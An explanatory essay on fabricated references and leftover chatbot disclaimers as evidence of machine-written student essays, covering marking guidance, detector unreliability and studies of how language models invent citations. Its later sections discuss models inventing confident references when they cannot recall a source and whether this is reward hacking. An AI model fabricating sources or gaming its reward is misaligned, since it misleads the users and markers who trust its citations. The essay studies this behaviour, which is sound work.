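# Fabricated references and leftover chatbot disclaimers as signs of machine-written essays

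## The two signs and the claims they are used to support

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT reached the public at the end of 2022, teachers have looked for ways to tell whether a student or a machine wrote an essay. Two visible signs have a reputation for settling the matter. One is a fabricated reference: a reference to a work that does not exist, whoever or whatever made it up. The other is an AI disclaimer, a sentence of chatbot output that identifies its writer as an AI or states an AI's limits. Both appear in this invented extract from a history essay:

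> Parliamentary enclosure fell hardest on cottagers who owned no land but relied on common grazing. Harrow and Pellington (2014) found that spending on poor relief doubled in forty Midland parishes within ten years of enclosure. As an AI language model, I cannot consult the parish accounts directly, but the pattern appears to hold across the region.
>
> Harrow, J. and Pellington, S. (2014) 'Cottagers, commons and the cost of relief', *Journal of Midland Agrarian History*, 31(2), pp. 114–139.

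Harrow, Pellington and their journal are invented. A marker who searched for the article would find nothing, and one who had read the third sentence would probably not bother to search. Some chatbot output almost certainly got into the essay. Either marker would quickly go further and conclude that a chatbot wrote the essay and the student cheated, but three sentences are not enough to tell who wrote the other two thousand words or what the course allowed.

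A chatbot is a language model, a program that its developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), guidance for teachers from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the UK's main exam boards, describes the prediction as "guessing" the most likely next word. By predicting text, a chatbot can produce what looks like a reference whether or not the work exists, and post-training leads it to address a user and refer to itself as an AI.

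Students put this output into their essays in several ways. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates. It found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% had ever put AI text directly into it (up from 8% in the 2025 survey and 3% in 2024). A quarter had edited generated text before using it, and 17% had edited generated text with a digital tool. The most common uses, asking for explanations of concepts (61%) and for research ideas (40%), need not leave any AI text in the essay.

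The two signs are not equally likely to appear by each of these routes. A disclaimer usually comes in with pasted text, and careful editing removes it. A fabricated reference can appear in an essay that contains no other chatbot text. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for reading on enclosure, copies one fabricated entry from the answer into the bibliography and writes every sentence unaided. That essay is AI-assisted, meaning that the student composed it and used a model for particular tasks, and not AI-written, meaning that a model composed it. Chatbot text can also enter an essay without being pasted. JCQ describes a criminology candidate who took AI-generated notes into a supervised assessment and copied them out word for word.

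### Where the rule of thumb comes from

The pairing of the two signs goes back to the first year or so of ChatGPT. Cesare Giulio Ardito, a mathematics lecturer at the University of Manchester, named both in Times Higher Education's *Can we spot AI-written content?*, written before Google dropped the name Bard for its chatbot in February 2024. The first was references to people or works that do not exist, and the second was expressions like "As an AI language model, I am unable to…" that users leave in by accident. The rule of thumb tends to leave out Ardito's caveat that work a model and a student produce together is much harder to spot. Ardito expected most students' work to be of that kind.

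The exam boards also moved early, and JCQ first published its AI guidance in April 2023. The April 2025 version gives teachers sixteen potential indicators of misuse, including references that no one can find or verify and warnings or provisos from the AI that a student includes inadvertently. The list also has much weaker items, such as American spelling and typed work from a student who normally writes by hand.

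Times Higher Education reported that, in the 2024 marking season, one academic's student had forgotten to remove a chatbot's statement that the content was AI-generated, and a professor had found an advert for an AI essay company in a paper's introduction. Such stories are memorable, but they don't show how often students leave these statements in, because nobody was counting the machine-written essays from which a student had deleted them. Some advice from the period was more cautious. Northern College, in Ontario, told staff who suspected a chatbot to check every source, and added that some AI tools can cite real ones.

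Some current university guidance still lists both signs. *Recognizing Possible Use of Generative AI*, which Memorial University in Canada published in January 2026, ranks them as "strong indicators", above factual errors and vague content. University of Liverpool's *Academic integrity process for the misuse of generative AI* lists false references and, as a separate entry, "direct speech to the user", with "certainly!" and "as an AI language model" as examples. AI disclaimers are one kind of leftover chatbot text, which is any words a chatbot addressed to its user, or any label from its interface, that remain in a submitted document. "Certainly!" is also leftover chatbot text, but it is not a disclaimer.

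Other guides include only one of the two signs, or neither. The University of Rochester's *Addressing AI Misuse*, compiled from the guidance of eleven other universities and a June 2026 conference presentation, lists fabricated sources first among nine signs and omits AI disclaimers. Utah State University's *AI in Teaching* and the staff guide from St George's, University of London, also include invented references but not disclaimers. The St George's guide is online but not current, as it still says that ChatGPT has limited knowledge of events after 2021. Erik Ofgang, who teaches writing in Connecticut, names neither sign in Tech & Learning's *10 Ways to Detect AI Writing Without Technology*, updated in June 2026, and relies mostly on style, such as clichés, lists and strings of short sentences.

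None of these guides explains why the disclaimer is no longer listed. Markers may seldom see one now, or the authors may have thought it too obvious to include. Present advice relies mostly on fabricated references, and the universities that list them generally attach a warning. Rochester says that no sign is conclusive by itself, and Liverpool offers its indicators "as guidance only".

### Why markers look for visible signs

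Other ways of spotting machine-written essays work poorly. Markers who go by general impression miss many of them. The University of New England's *Debunking the Myth* cites a 2024 study at the University of Reading in which the vast majority of wholly AI-generated submissions went undetected, and scored 6% higher on average than real students' work.

AI detectors, which estimate from the wording alone how likely a text is to be machine-written, have a different weakness. A plagiarism checker points to an existing source that the marker can compare with the essay, but a detector gives only a probability. In James Cook University's *Researchers warn AI detection tools unfit for student assessment*, Wayne Bradshaw, co-author of a study of detectors, objects that nobody can independently verify this estimate. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre adds that a score does not distinguish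 a paragraph that AI generated from one that a student drafted and then asked a chatbot to clean up.

According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Lucky E. Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University and the founder of an AI company, ran 81 sample essays through Turnitin, a detector that many universities already have. Some were written entirely by ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, some entirely by people, and the rest were mixtures. Turnitin flagged none of the wholly human essays. Its estimates of the AI-generated share were often too high when a model had written between 15% and 40% of the words, and consistently too low when a model had written between 70% and 100%.

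Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that the scores do move in the right direction, that a small set of artificially mixed documents may not resemble real submissions, and that the company tests to keep false positives under 1%. The point about sample size is fair, but it also weakens the reassuring finding of no false alarms. Even if all 81 essays had been human work, that finding would have been compatible with a false-positive rate (the share of human-written essays that show the sign) as high as about 3.6%. Only some of the 81 were human work, so the true upper bound is higher. The errors in amount are also the kind that harm a marker most, because overstating light use and understating heavy use makes the two harder to tell apart, and a marker usually needs to know which occurred.

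Other people can check a fabricated reference or a disclaimer for themselves, which they cannot do with an AI-detection score. Anyone on a misconduct panel can search for Harrow and Pellington or read the disclaimer on the page. The University of Adelaide's *Beyond the gut feeling* (2025) tells staff that a Turnitin AI score or a "feeling" about style is not sufficient evidence, and lists references first among the things they might bring instead. *Guidance for Faculty on Addressing AI-Related Academic Integrity Issues*, from Harvard's Bok Center, lists AI checkers as unreliable indicators and hallucinated sources as useful ones. This seems right as far as it goes, but a marker who is certain about the sign may become just as certain about everything they infer from it. Even when a cited article clearly does not exist, it can remain unclear who or what wrote the essay.

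### Three claims that markers run together

"The student used ChatGPT" can mean that chatbot output is in the file, that a chatbot wrote the essay, or that the student broke a rule. Four imaginary students illustrate how these claims differ. Aisha, Ben and Chloe each submit an essay containing the extract above. Dan's essay contains the Harrow and Pellington reference but no disclaimer.

| What happened | Chatbot output in the file? | Chatbot wrote the essay? | Student broke a rule? |
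|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha pasted a whole essay from a chatbot, against the course rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben wrote the essay but pasted in this one paragraph, against the rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe pasted a whole essay on a course that allows this with acknowledgement, and acknowledged it | Yes | Yes | Not by using AI; perhaps by citing an article that does not exist |
| Dan used no AI and made up the article to pad the bibliography | No | No | Yes |

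A leftover disclaimer is good evidence that the file contains chatbot output, unless the essay is about chatbots and quotes such a disclaimer. It does not distinguish Aisha's case from Ben's. A fabricated reference is weaker evidence of chatbot output, as Dan's case shows. How much weaker depends on the likelihood ratios, which compare how often each sign appears in machine-written and human-written essays.

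A fabricated reference can, however, be stronger evidence than a leftover disclaimer that a student broke a rule. Harvard's Bok Center points out that non-existent sources raise a question of academic integrity however the student produced the work. A marker therefore doesn't have to establish the two claims about chatbots before the claim that a rule was broken. Dan, for example, broke a rule even though both claims about chatbots are false in his case.

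Rules also differ. JCQ, which represents the UK exam boards, defines AI misuse as using a tool without appropriate acknowledgement and submitting work that is not one's own. A candidate who identifies a passage as AI output gets no credit for it, but JCQ does not treat this as malpractice. Some university courses permit far more. Students disagree too, with 15% of Stephenson and Armstrong's respondents considering it acceptable to include AI text directly in assessed work.

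As AI use becomes more common, evidence that a student used it becomes weaker evidence of misconduct. In *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, Jha (2026) discusses Turnitin's finding that 53.6% of Australian tertiary submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI, and that a tenth contained more than 80% AI-written content. Jha cautions that a high score could reflect use the student had disclosed. The 53.6% is therefore not a cheating rate. Ardito had already shifted the question in the same way, from whether a model was involved to whether its use amounts to misconduct.

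### When the sign is missing

Even if a disclaimer shows that an essay contains a chatbot's words, the lack of one doesn't show that the essay is probably free of them. Much of the trouble with the rule of thumb comes from assuming that it does. In the UK survey, twice as many students had edited AI text before using it as had ever put it in directly, and one read-through is enough to catch "As an AI language model". References that check out are no guarantee either, since a chatbot can supply real ones.

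The two signs mostly reveal AI use by students who did not reread their work or look up their sources. A student who generates the same essay but spends twenty minutes checking it leaves neither sign. A marker who relies on these signs alone may therefore underestimate how many students used AI.

JCQ's guidance adds confusion by listing both a lack of references where the task requires them and references that cannot be verified as signs of machine writing. Each is reasonable to notice, but a marker who already suspects a student will take either one as confirmation.

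### Three kinds of faulty citation

A marker has to be sure that a reference is fabricated before counting it as evidence. Two other faults resemble fabrication, and J. M. Neeson's *Commoners* (Cambridge University Press, 1993), a real book on the extract's subject, can illustrate both.

A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets some details wrong, such as the authors, year, journal or page numbers. "Neeson, J. M. (1998) *Commoners*, Oxford University Press" is corrupted because the book exists but the year and publisher are wrong. An unsupported citation correctly references a real work that does not say what the essay claims. For example, an essay might give the correct details for Neeson's book but cite it as showing that enclosure left commoners better off, when Neeson argues that enclosure did them great harm. The Harrow and Pellington article is fabricated because no such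 work exists.

A reference is fabricated if the work does not exist, even if the author does. JCQ warns that some tools have given false references to books or articles by real authors, and an imaginary article under Neeson's name would be as fabricated as one by Harrow. The University of Glasgow's *Academic Judgement, Not Detection Software* has separate entries for non-existent references, garbled author names, and references that exist but do not support the claims made. Many other lists group these under a word like "hallucinated", which implies that a machine was responsible. "Fabricated" leaves open who or what was responsible and does not imply intent.

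The difference between fabricated and corrupted references can decide a case. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a case summary from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a postgraduate accused of using hallucinated references. The student replied that they had probably recorded real references incorrectly, and produced the sources. A quick search may not reveal the difference, because a badly corrupted reference can return as few results as a fabricated one. An unsupported citation points to a source that a search will find, so the marker discovers the fault only by reading the source.

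## How language models come to invent references

A chatbot that answers without searching the web can draw only on its parameters for information about books and articles. Parameters are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. They make some words more likely than others to follow a given stretch of text, but they do not store bibliographies as lists of entries. The chatbot therefore produces a reference the same way it produces any other sentence, without looking it up in a catalogue.

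### One reference, field by field

The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software adds one of the likelier ones to the text. The model then repeats the calculation with the longer text. When a student asks for a journal article, the model is very likely to follow the standard format of a reference, with surname, initial, year, title, journal, volume and pages. Countless bibliographies use that format, so the model seldom gets it wrong. Filling in the details correctly is harder, because each field needs the one name or number that belongs to that work.

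A language model reproduces the reference for a famous work correctly because many documents in its training text repeat the same authors and title, which makes the true details the likely ones. An obscure article may appear there only once or twice, which is not enough to make its real title more likely than all the other titles that would fit. The model then writes one of those, unless it is even more likely to write that it has no reference to offer.

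*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) examines a reference made in this way. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model replied with a complete reference to an article that does not exist.

| Field | What GPT-4.1 wrote | Where it came from |
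|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, P., Raghunathan, B., Sciandra, R., & Sikora, J. | At least the first two surnames match a genuine study |
| Year | 2010 | Invented |
| Title, before the colon | RFM and CLV | The title of a different genuine study |
| Title, after the colon | Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | Invented |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
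| Volume, issue, pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Invented |

The request made marketing surnames likely, and after "Chitturi", "Raghunathan" was a likely next name. CLV stands for customer lifetime value, a term that often appears with RFM, and almost any phrase about customer data could follow the colon. A title like that suits a journal with "Digital Marketing" in its name, and the numbers look like those of the first article in a volume. The year 2010 is an odd answer to a request for recent work, but it is common in bibliographies. Niimi inferred the origins from resemblance, without looking inside the model, so this order of events is a reconstruction. However, nothing checked the finished entry against a record of real publications.

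Niimi tested how well known a paper must be for a model to cite it correctly. He had GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were corrupted references to real papers, and 17 were fabricated. Among the real papers, accuracy began to rise with citation count at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced entries almost word for word. These thresholds are approximate because they come from only 100 references and one model. A specialist article on a subject such as parish poor relief is unlikely to have 1,200 citations.

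Models also get some parts of a reference wrong more often than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collected 108,000 references from nine models whose weights anyone can download. When they asked for fifteen references at a time, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right, while the best got 40% of the titles right. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that when the author list is wrong, the model has usually kept the correct first author and invented the rest. Niimi found that models learn titles and first authors before other details. A typical corrupted reference from a chatbot therefore has a real title, the right first author and the wrong co-authors.

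Studies disagree on how reliably language models get publication years right. Niimi concluded that GPT-4.1 had hardly learned them, while Chen and colleagues found them about as reliable as titles. Topaz and colleagues found the year correct in 95.8% of cases, but they counted only references whose title and identifier already pointed to the same real paper.

You can't tell from tidy formatting whether a reference is real. Chen and colleagues asked for references in eight styles, including Harvard, APA and Chicago, and error rates differed between styles by less than four percentage points in any field. Position in the list mattered more. The first two references in an answer were the most accurate, and quality dropped sharply after them, presumably because the model had already listed the works it could recall best.

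### What Naser counted

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave the same prompts to ten models from seven developers, on topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and AI. The main prompt asked for at least eight papers and told the model to cite only those it was confident existed, two instructions that conflict when the topic is obscure. The models produced 69,557 references without web search. Naser's software searched three scholarly databases for each reference and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60% of the score and the authors and year for 20% each. References that scored 80 or more counted as verified.

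By that standard, 40,529 references passed and 29,028 (41.7%) failed. The failure rate ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The breakdown of the failures by score shows that these figures are not rates of invention, although Naser calls every failure a hallucination.

| Best match score | Naser's name for the group | Share of the failures |
|---|---|---|
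| 65–79 | Probable real | 58.3% |
| 50–64 | Near miss | 31% |
| 30–49 | Distant chimera | 4.7% |
| Below 30 | Fabrication | 6.0% |

Most of the failures were probably real works with some details wrong. Naser had a separate model with web search look up 75 references from the top group, and 71 were real. Outright inventions, which resembled nothing in the databases, made up 6.0% of the failures, or about 2.5% of all the references. The two middle groups are harder to interpret, because a score of 55 might come from a garbled real title or from an invented title that shares words with a real one. On these figures, between 2.5% and about 17% of all the references were to works that do not exist.

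Counting the probable real works as real also narrows the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Haiku's failure rate falls from 56.8% to 22.8%, because most of its failures were close to genuine papers. GPT-5-mini's rate falls only from 11.4% to 9.3%, because few of its errors were small slips in a real reference. Over a third were what Naser calls distant chimeras, which are loosely based on real work and heavily altered. So when a search fails to find a reference, the work is less likely to be real if the reference came from GPT-5-mini than if it came from Haiku.

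The differences between subjects fit the account of famous and obscure works. AI research, which is widely available on the open web, had the lowest failure rate at 26.6%, and structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals, had the highest at 50.1%. The verified references were also cited unusually often, with a median of at least 359 citations for each model. Naser puts the median paper in these fields at 50 to 100. All ten models did worse when asked for recent advances than when asked for influential older papers. Only the direction of that difference is usable, because Naser's rates for the two wordings, 74.1% and 55.0%, are too high to fit an overall rate of 41.7%. The overall rate may be lower because it includes prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from. Naser tested no humanities subject, so the failure rate for references in a history essay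 is unknown.

Naser also ran a control in which the models explained the same topics but were told not to cite any papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference, and Naser concludes that models invent references only when a user asks for them. The control does not support so broad a conclusion, because it shows only that the models followed the instruction. Naser did not test prompts that don't mention sources, such as a student's "write me 2,000 words on enclosure."

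Naser's results on repetition are more useful, and they are what the mechanism would predict. When only one of the ten models gave a title, it could be confirmed in the databases 16.5% of the time. The figure rose to 87.4% when two models gave it and 95.6% when three or more did. When one model answered the same prompt three times, 28.6% of the references that appeared once were verifiable, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. A model repeats a work it recalls from its training text, whereas a pieced-together reference changes between runs because it depends on which of many plausible tokens the model happens to pick.

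### Why the tests give such different rates

In an early study recounted by Naser, Walters and Wilder (2023) had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Few students still use either model, but the pattern has held, and newer models invent fewer references but still invent some.

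Later tests do not show a consistent decline in invented references. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on forty areas of computer science and found that between 14.23% (DeepSeek) and 94.93% (Tencent's Hunyuan) of the references were invalid. Their test required an exact number of references, at least ten, and forbade apologies or any other text outside the list, so a model that could not recall enough works had no permitted way to say so. Xu and colleagues describe the results as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

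A model's failure rate can differ widely between tests, as results for the two models in both GhostCite and Naser's audit show. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick failed on 33.5% of references in Naser's audit and 45.8% in GhostCite, while DeepSeek V3.1 failed on 28.9% in Naser's audit and 14.2% in GhostCite. The tests used different prompts and subjects, and they defined failure differently, as GhostCite compared only titles. Both tests found higher failure rates for recent works. In GhostCite, the share of invalid references rose from 27.6% of those dated 2000 to 98.75% of those dated 2025, a year from which many models had few or no papers in their training data.

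Topaz and colleagues set a task closer to a student's. In a test published in September 2026, they removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They called a reference fabricated if none of four scholarly indexes held a paper with its title. Of the 24,518 responses, each a single reference or a refusal, 55.4% were fabricated references. That average combines flagship models with very small ones and is not typical of either. Rates ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral.

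Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of its responses, but it declined to give one in 52.1%. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined, fabricated 13.0%. A student who asks Opus 4.8 will therefore receive fewer fabricated references than one who asks Sonnet 4.5, but a marker sees only the references a model supplied, so 21.3% is the relevant figure for the marker. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and each of the other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time.

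Fifty of the 69 gaps were places where the published paper had contained a fabricated reference. Some of those sentences may have had no well-known source for the models to recall, which would make the test harder than most essay questions. The references the models invented had little in common with the published fabrications, which suggests that the models made up each one afresh.

Newer models do better but are still unreliable. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses and gave a wholly accurate one in 31.8%. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses, but got every detail right in only 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on that stricter measure, at 54.6%. As models improve, corrupted references replace some of the fabricated ones. The newest model tested dates from May 2026, so these results don't directly cover the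 models released in the autumn.

### What web search changes

When a chatbot searches, the software sends a query to a search engine and adds the results to the text from which the model predicts. The model will then most likely copy the author, title and link from those results. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) surveys systems that ground references in scholarly databases and reports that they consistently reduce both fabricated references and errors in individual fields. But the model still writes the reference token by token, and it can depart from the results or answer without having searched.

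In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, published in April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch measured how often that happens. They collected the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave as sources with search switched on, and tried each one. If an address did not work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. They counted a dead address as fabricated if it had never been archived, and as stale if it had, meaning that a real page had since gone offline.

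Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were fabricated, depending on the system. The two deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, together fabricated 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary chatbots with search. Nearly all of that gap comes from Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fabricated 13.3%. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, less than most of the ordinary chatbots. Rao and colleagues suspect that a model writing up material from many pages blends their addresses into new ones, though they could not inspect the systems to check. Four OpenAI models gave no stale links, so every dead link they gave had never been archived. This suggests that they were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

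These percentages are not comparable with the ones for models without search. The study would miss a wrong author or title beside a working link, and it would count a real page as fabricated if the archive had never saved it. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but the second error pushes them up. The systems compared were also at least a year old by the end of 2026. Even so, a reference from a chatbot with search is much safer than one from memory, though still not safe enough to submit unchecked.

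Turning on a chatbot's search setting does not guarantee that it searches. When Xu and colleagues repeated GhostCite with online search and step-by-step reasoning turned on, the average rate of invalid references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rate rose by sixteen points. They used the models through another company's service, and they warn that its search setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools. These results therefore don't show that search is unhelpful, but a student who says they had search on may have had no more help than these models did.

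Checking the output works better than search alone. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link is live, and let them correct their own answers. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two also ended below 1%. *Paper Pilot* (2026), an account of a system for drafting scientific papers, reports a similar effect. When required to cite sources, GPT-5.2 gave 135 different references, of which 34 (25.2%) had an identifier that did not exist or belonged to another paper. Some of the 34 may have been real works with the wrong identifier, which would make them corrupted rather than fabricated. With the system's citation controls in place, neither of the two models tested fabricated any of 168 references.

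### Why models answer when they cannot recall

Missing knowledge explains why a reference is wrong, but not why the model gives one instead of saying that it does not know of a suitable source. Its training may not have made that reply likely enough, or may have made it unlikely by rewarding answers that look well supported. The people or programs that rate a chatbot's answers seldom have time to look up the references, and an unchecked invented reference looks as good as a real one.

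Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi summarises a related argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that ordinary training and testing reward a model for confident guesses but not for admitting ignorance, like an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but do not measure them separately.

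Naboulsi pre-registered the study, published in November 2026, by fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any answers. Its 900 questions covered US case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but little-cited works, and a third had no correct reference because Naboulsi had made up what they asked for. Naboulsi tested three families of models, each at four stages of training. The base stage comes before any post-training. In the later stages, developers train the model on example answers and then reward the answers that people or automatic checks prefer.

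Each model answered each question under four conditions: with no added instruction, with a request for at least two academic references, with a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and with a request for a long answer that did not mention sources. The last condition was meant to separate the effect of asking for references from the effect of asking for more text. Naboulsi classed an answer as fabricated if at least one of its references was fabricated.

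Asking for references had the clearest effect. It raised the share of answers with a fabricated reference from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models, mostly because the base models stopped giving references. Asking for a long answer raised the share in post-trained models only to about 45%, so length does not account for the rise. Naboulsi's analysis as registered, before a correction to the checking step, gives a smaller rise, from 31.7% to 57.2%. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rise in post-trained models stayed almost the same, but one of the new models, a base model, also fabricated more when asked for references, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

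Post-training also increased fabrication under every instruction. On the little-cited works, the share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% at the base stage to 56.7% at the last. Most of the increase came when developers trained the models on example answers, before they rewarded preferred ones. This timing counts against the idea that the reward is to blame, as does the failure of Naboulsi's main prediction. If reward drove the behaviour, fabrication should have risen most steeply on the little-cited works, where a real reference exists but the model probably cannot recall it, so the reward would most favour inventing one. Fabrication rose about as steeply on the well-known works, and with the three extra models included, it rose slightly less steeply on the little-cited ones.

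Naboulsi showed that a carelessly designed reward would encourage models to invent references. A simple scoring program, trained only on surface features such as the number of references and how plausible the names looked, rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of references, so the program was rewarding quantity. Nobody has shown that companies' reward models work this way, but it would be an easy mistake to make.

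Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply references when told to, whether or not any reward ever favoured invented ones. Separating the effect of the reward from that of following instructions would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, which this study did not do. The measurements are also rough. A language model did much of the checking, and by Naboulsi's own reading, about four in five of the references it labelled fabricated really were. No second person checked that reading. All the models studied were open and smaller than the leading commercial chatbots.

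Chen and colleagues' results help connect the two explanations. They required the base and post-trained versions of one model, Qwen3-30B, to produce references. When the prompt asked for fifteen, only 2.3% of the base version's references and 3.1% of the post-trained version's were correct in every field. In Naboulsi's model families, which were free to leave references out, the base versions rarely gave any. So post-training seems to have little effect on what a model can recall, but to make it much more likely to invent what it can't. This comparison rests on one pair of models in one test and a different set in another, but it would explain why post-training can increase the number of fabricated references without reducing what a model knows.

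Leading commercial models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of factual questions, run by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, that measures both what a model knows and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. One result is how often a model guessed, as a share of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model that got 900 of 1,000 questions right and answered 59 of the other 100 wrongly would score 59%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% in November 2026. In October the firm had put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

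The questions in this test ask for facts rather than citations, and a model that declines an obscure factual question might still supply two references when a student insists on them, as Naboulsi's models did. Still, the scores suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a developer has trained a model. The results from Topaz and colleagues also suggest this, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half of their requests and most of the other models never declined.

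## How a chatbot's remarks about itself end up in an essay

When a chatbot cannot recall a source, it may invent one or reply that it has none to offer. Such a reply is an AI disclaimer because it states one of the chatbot's limits. Whether a request produces a fabricated reference or a disclaimer depends largely on how the developer trained the chatbot, and a student who pastes the answer without reading it hands in whichever one it contains.

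### Why assistants write about themselves

Before post-training, a model continues text in the style of its training documents, nearly all of which were written by people. Given the words "The hardest decision I ever made was", it goes on to describe a person's decision and is very unlikely to add that it is a computer program.

If the example answers developers use in post-training include statements of what an assistant cannot do, the model becomes likely to write similar sentences in similar places. Alex Glynn, of the University of Louisville's health sciences library, collects published papers that seem to contain undeclared chatbot text. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) explains that developers train chatbots to warn users about limits such as the knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. Someone who asks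 about drug trials, for example, needs to know that newer trials may exist. Developers also train chatbots to be conversational, and Glynn compares openings such as "Certainly, here is..." to the way helpful customer service staff talk.

A chatbot's disclaimers are predicted text, like everything else it writes, and they can be false just as its references can. For example, a chatbot with web search switched on can still write that it has no access to current information.

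Requests about recent events are the clearest trigger for these remarks. One article in Glynn's collection, on a possible treatment for COVID-19, includes the words "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023" just before a claim that clinical data were limited. Glynn also finds that chatbots refer users elsewhere when a subject is very technical or the training text has little on it. An article on HIV contains three such passages, one suggesting that the user speak to healthcare professionals. When asked about particular records, a chatbot can respond that it lacks access to them. A case report on an infant injured during treatment contained an apology for having no "real-time information or patient-specific data". The disclaimer about parish accounts in the invented enclosure essay is of this type.

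Student assignments can also trigger disclaimers by asking for personal experience or opinion, which scientific papers seldom contain. A chatbot has never worked in a team, and developers may train it not to take sides on disputed questions, so its answer to "Describe a time when you worked in a team" or "Do you think zoos should exist?" may open by saying so. Glynn's papers offer no evidence on either type of question. The wording of the request probably matters as much as the subject. If a student pastes in the question unchanged, "you" refers to the chatbot. Asking instead for a first-person reflection by a second-year nurse gives the model a character to write as, which makes a disclaimer less likely.

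### From the chat window to the file

A chatbot often puts a greeting before the text a user requested and an offer of further help after it. A student who pastes the whole reply into an essay includes these remarks too, unless they delete them. The introduction to one paper on lithium batteries, evidently pasted from a chatbot's reply, began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic:" and ran into the first real sentence without a space. The journal later retracted the paper.

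In the infant's case report, the words "In summary, the management of bilateral iatrogenic" lead directly into "I'm very sorry". Someone probably pasted a refusal into text from elsewhere, perhaps from another chatbot answer or from the authors. The apology shows that the file contains chatbot output, but not where the interrupted sentence came from.

Users can also copy labels from the chatbot's interface by accident. Early versions of ChatGPT had a button marked "Regenerate response", which asked for another attempt at the answer, and users who selected too much text copied its label. In a correction to a 2023 article in the journal *Toxins*, the researchers explained that they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some new passages and had forgotten to remove the label "in their haste". If that is true, the article was only AI-assisted, but the label would have looked the same if ChatGPT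 had written all of it.

Most recorded student cases are single anecdotes, such as one Times Higher Education reported of a student who left in a statement that the content was AI-generated. Even a rough count has to rely on evidence from published papers.

### What Glynn found in 500 papers

Glynn searched Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases, including "as an AI language model" and "certainly, here are", and added papers from a list kept by Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn research. Glynn then read each result and dropped those in which the context justified the phrase, as it might in a paper about chatbots. The analysis covers the first 500 documents, made up of 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Software searched the suspicious passages for eight features.

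| Feature | Share of the 500 documents |
|---|---|
| First person singular ("I", "my") | 55.2% |
| Mention of a knowledge cutoff or last update | 49.0% |
| "Certainly, here is" or "Certainly, here are" | 31.8% |
| Advice to consult newer or better sources | 20.6% |
| Second person ("you", "your") | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response" | 11.6% |
| Self-identification as a language model | 8.6% |
| Statement that the chatbot lacks access to data | 8.6% |

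The shares add up to almost 200%, so the average document had about two of these features. Some phrases are counted twice, however. "As of my last knowledge update" counts as a mention of a cutoff and, because of "my", as use of the first person, so the top row is not independent of the rows below it.

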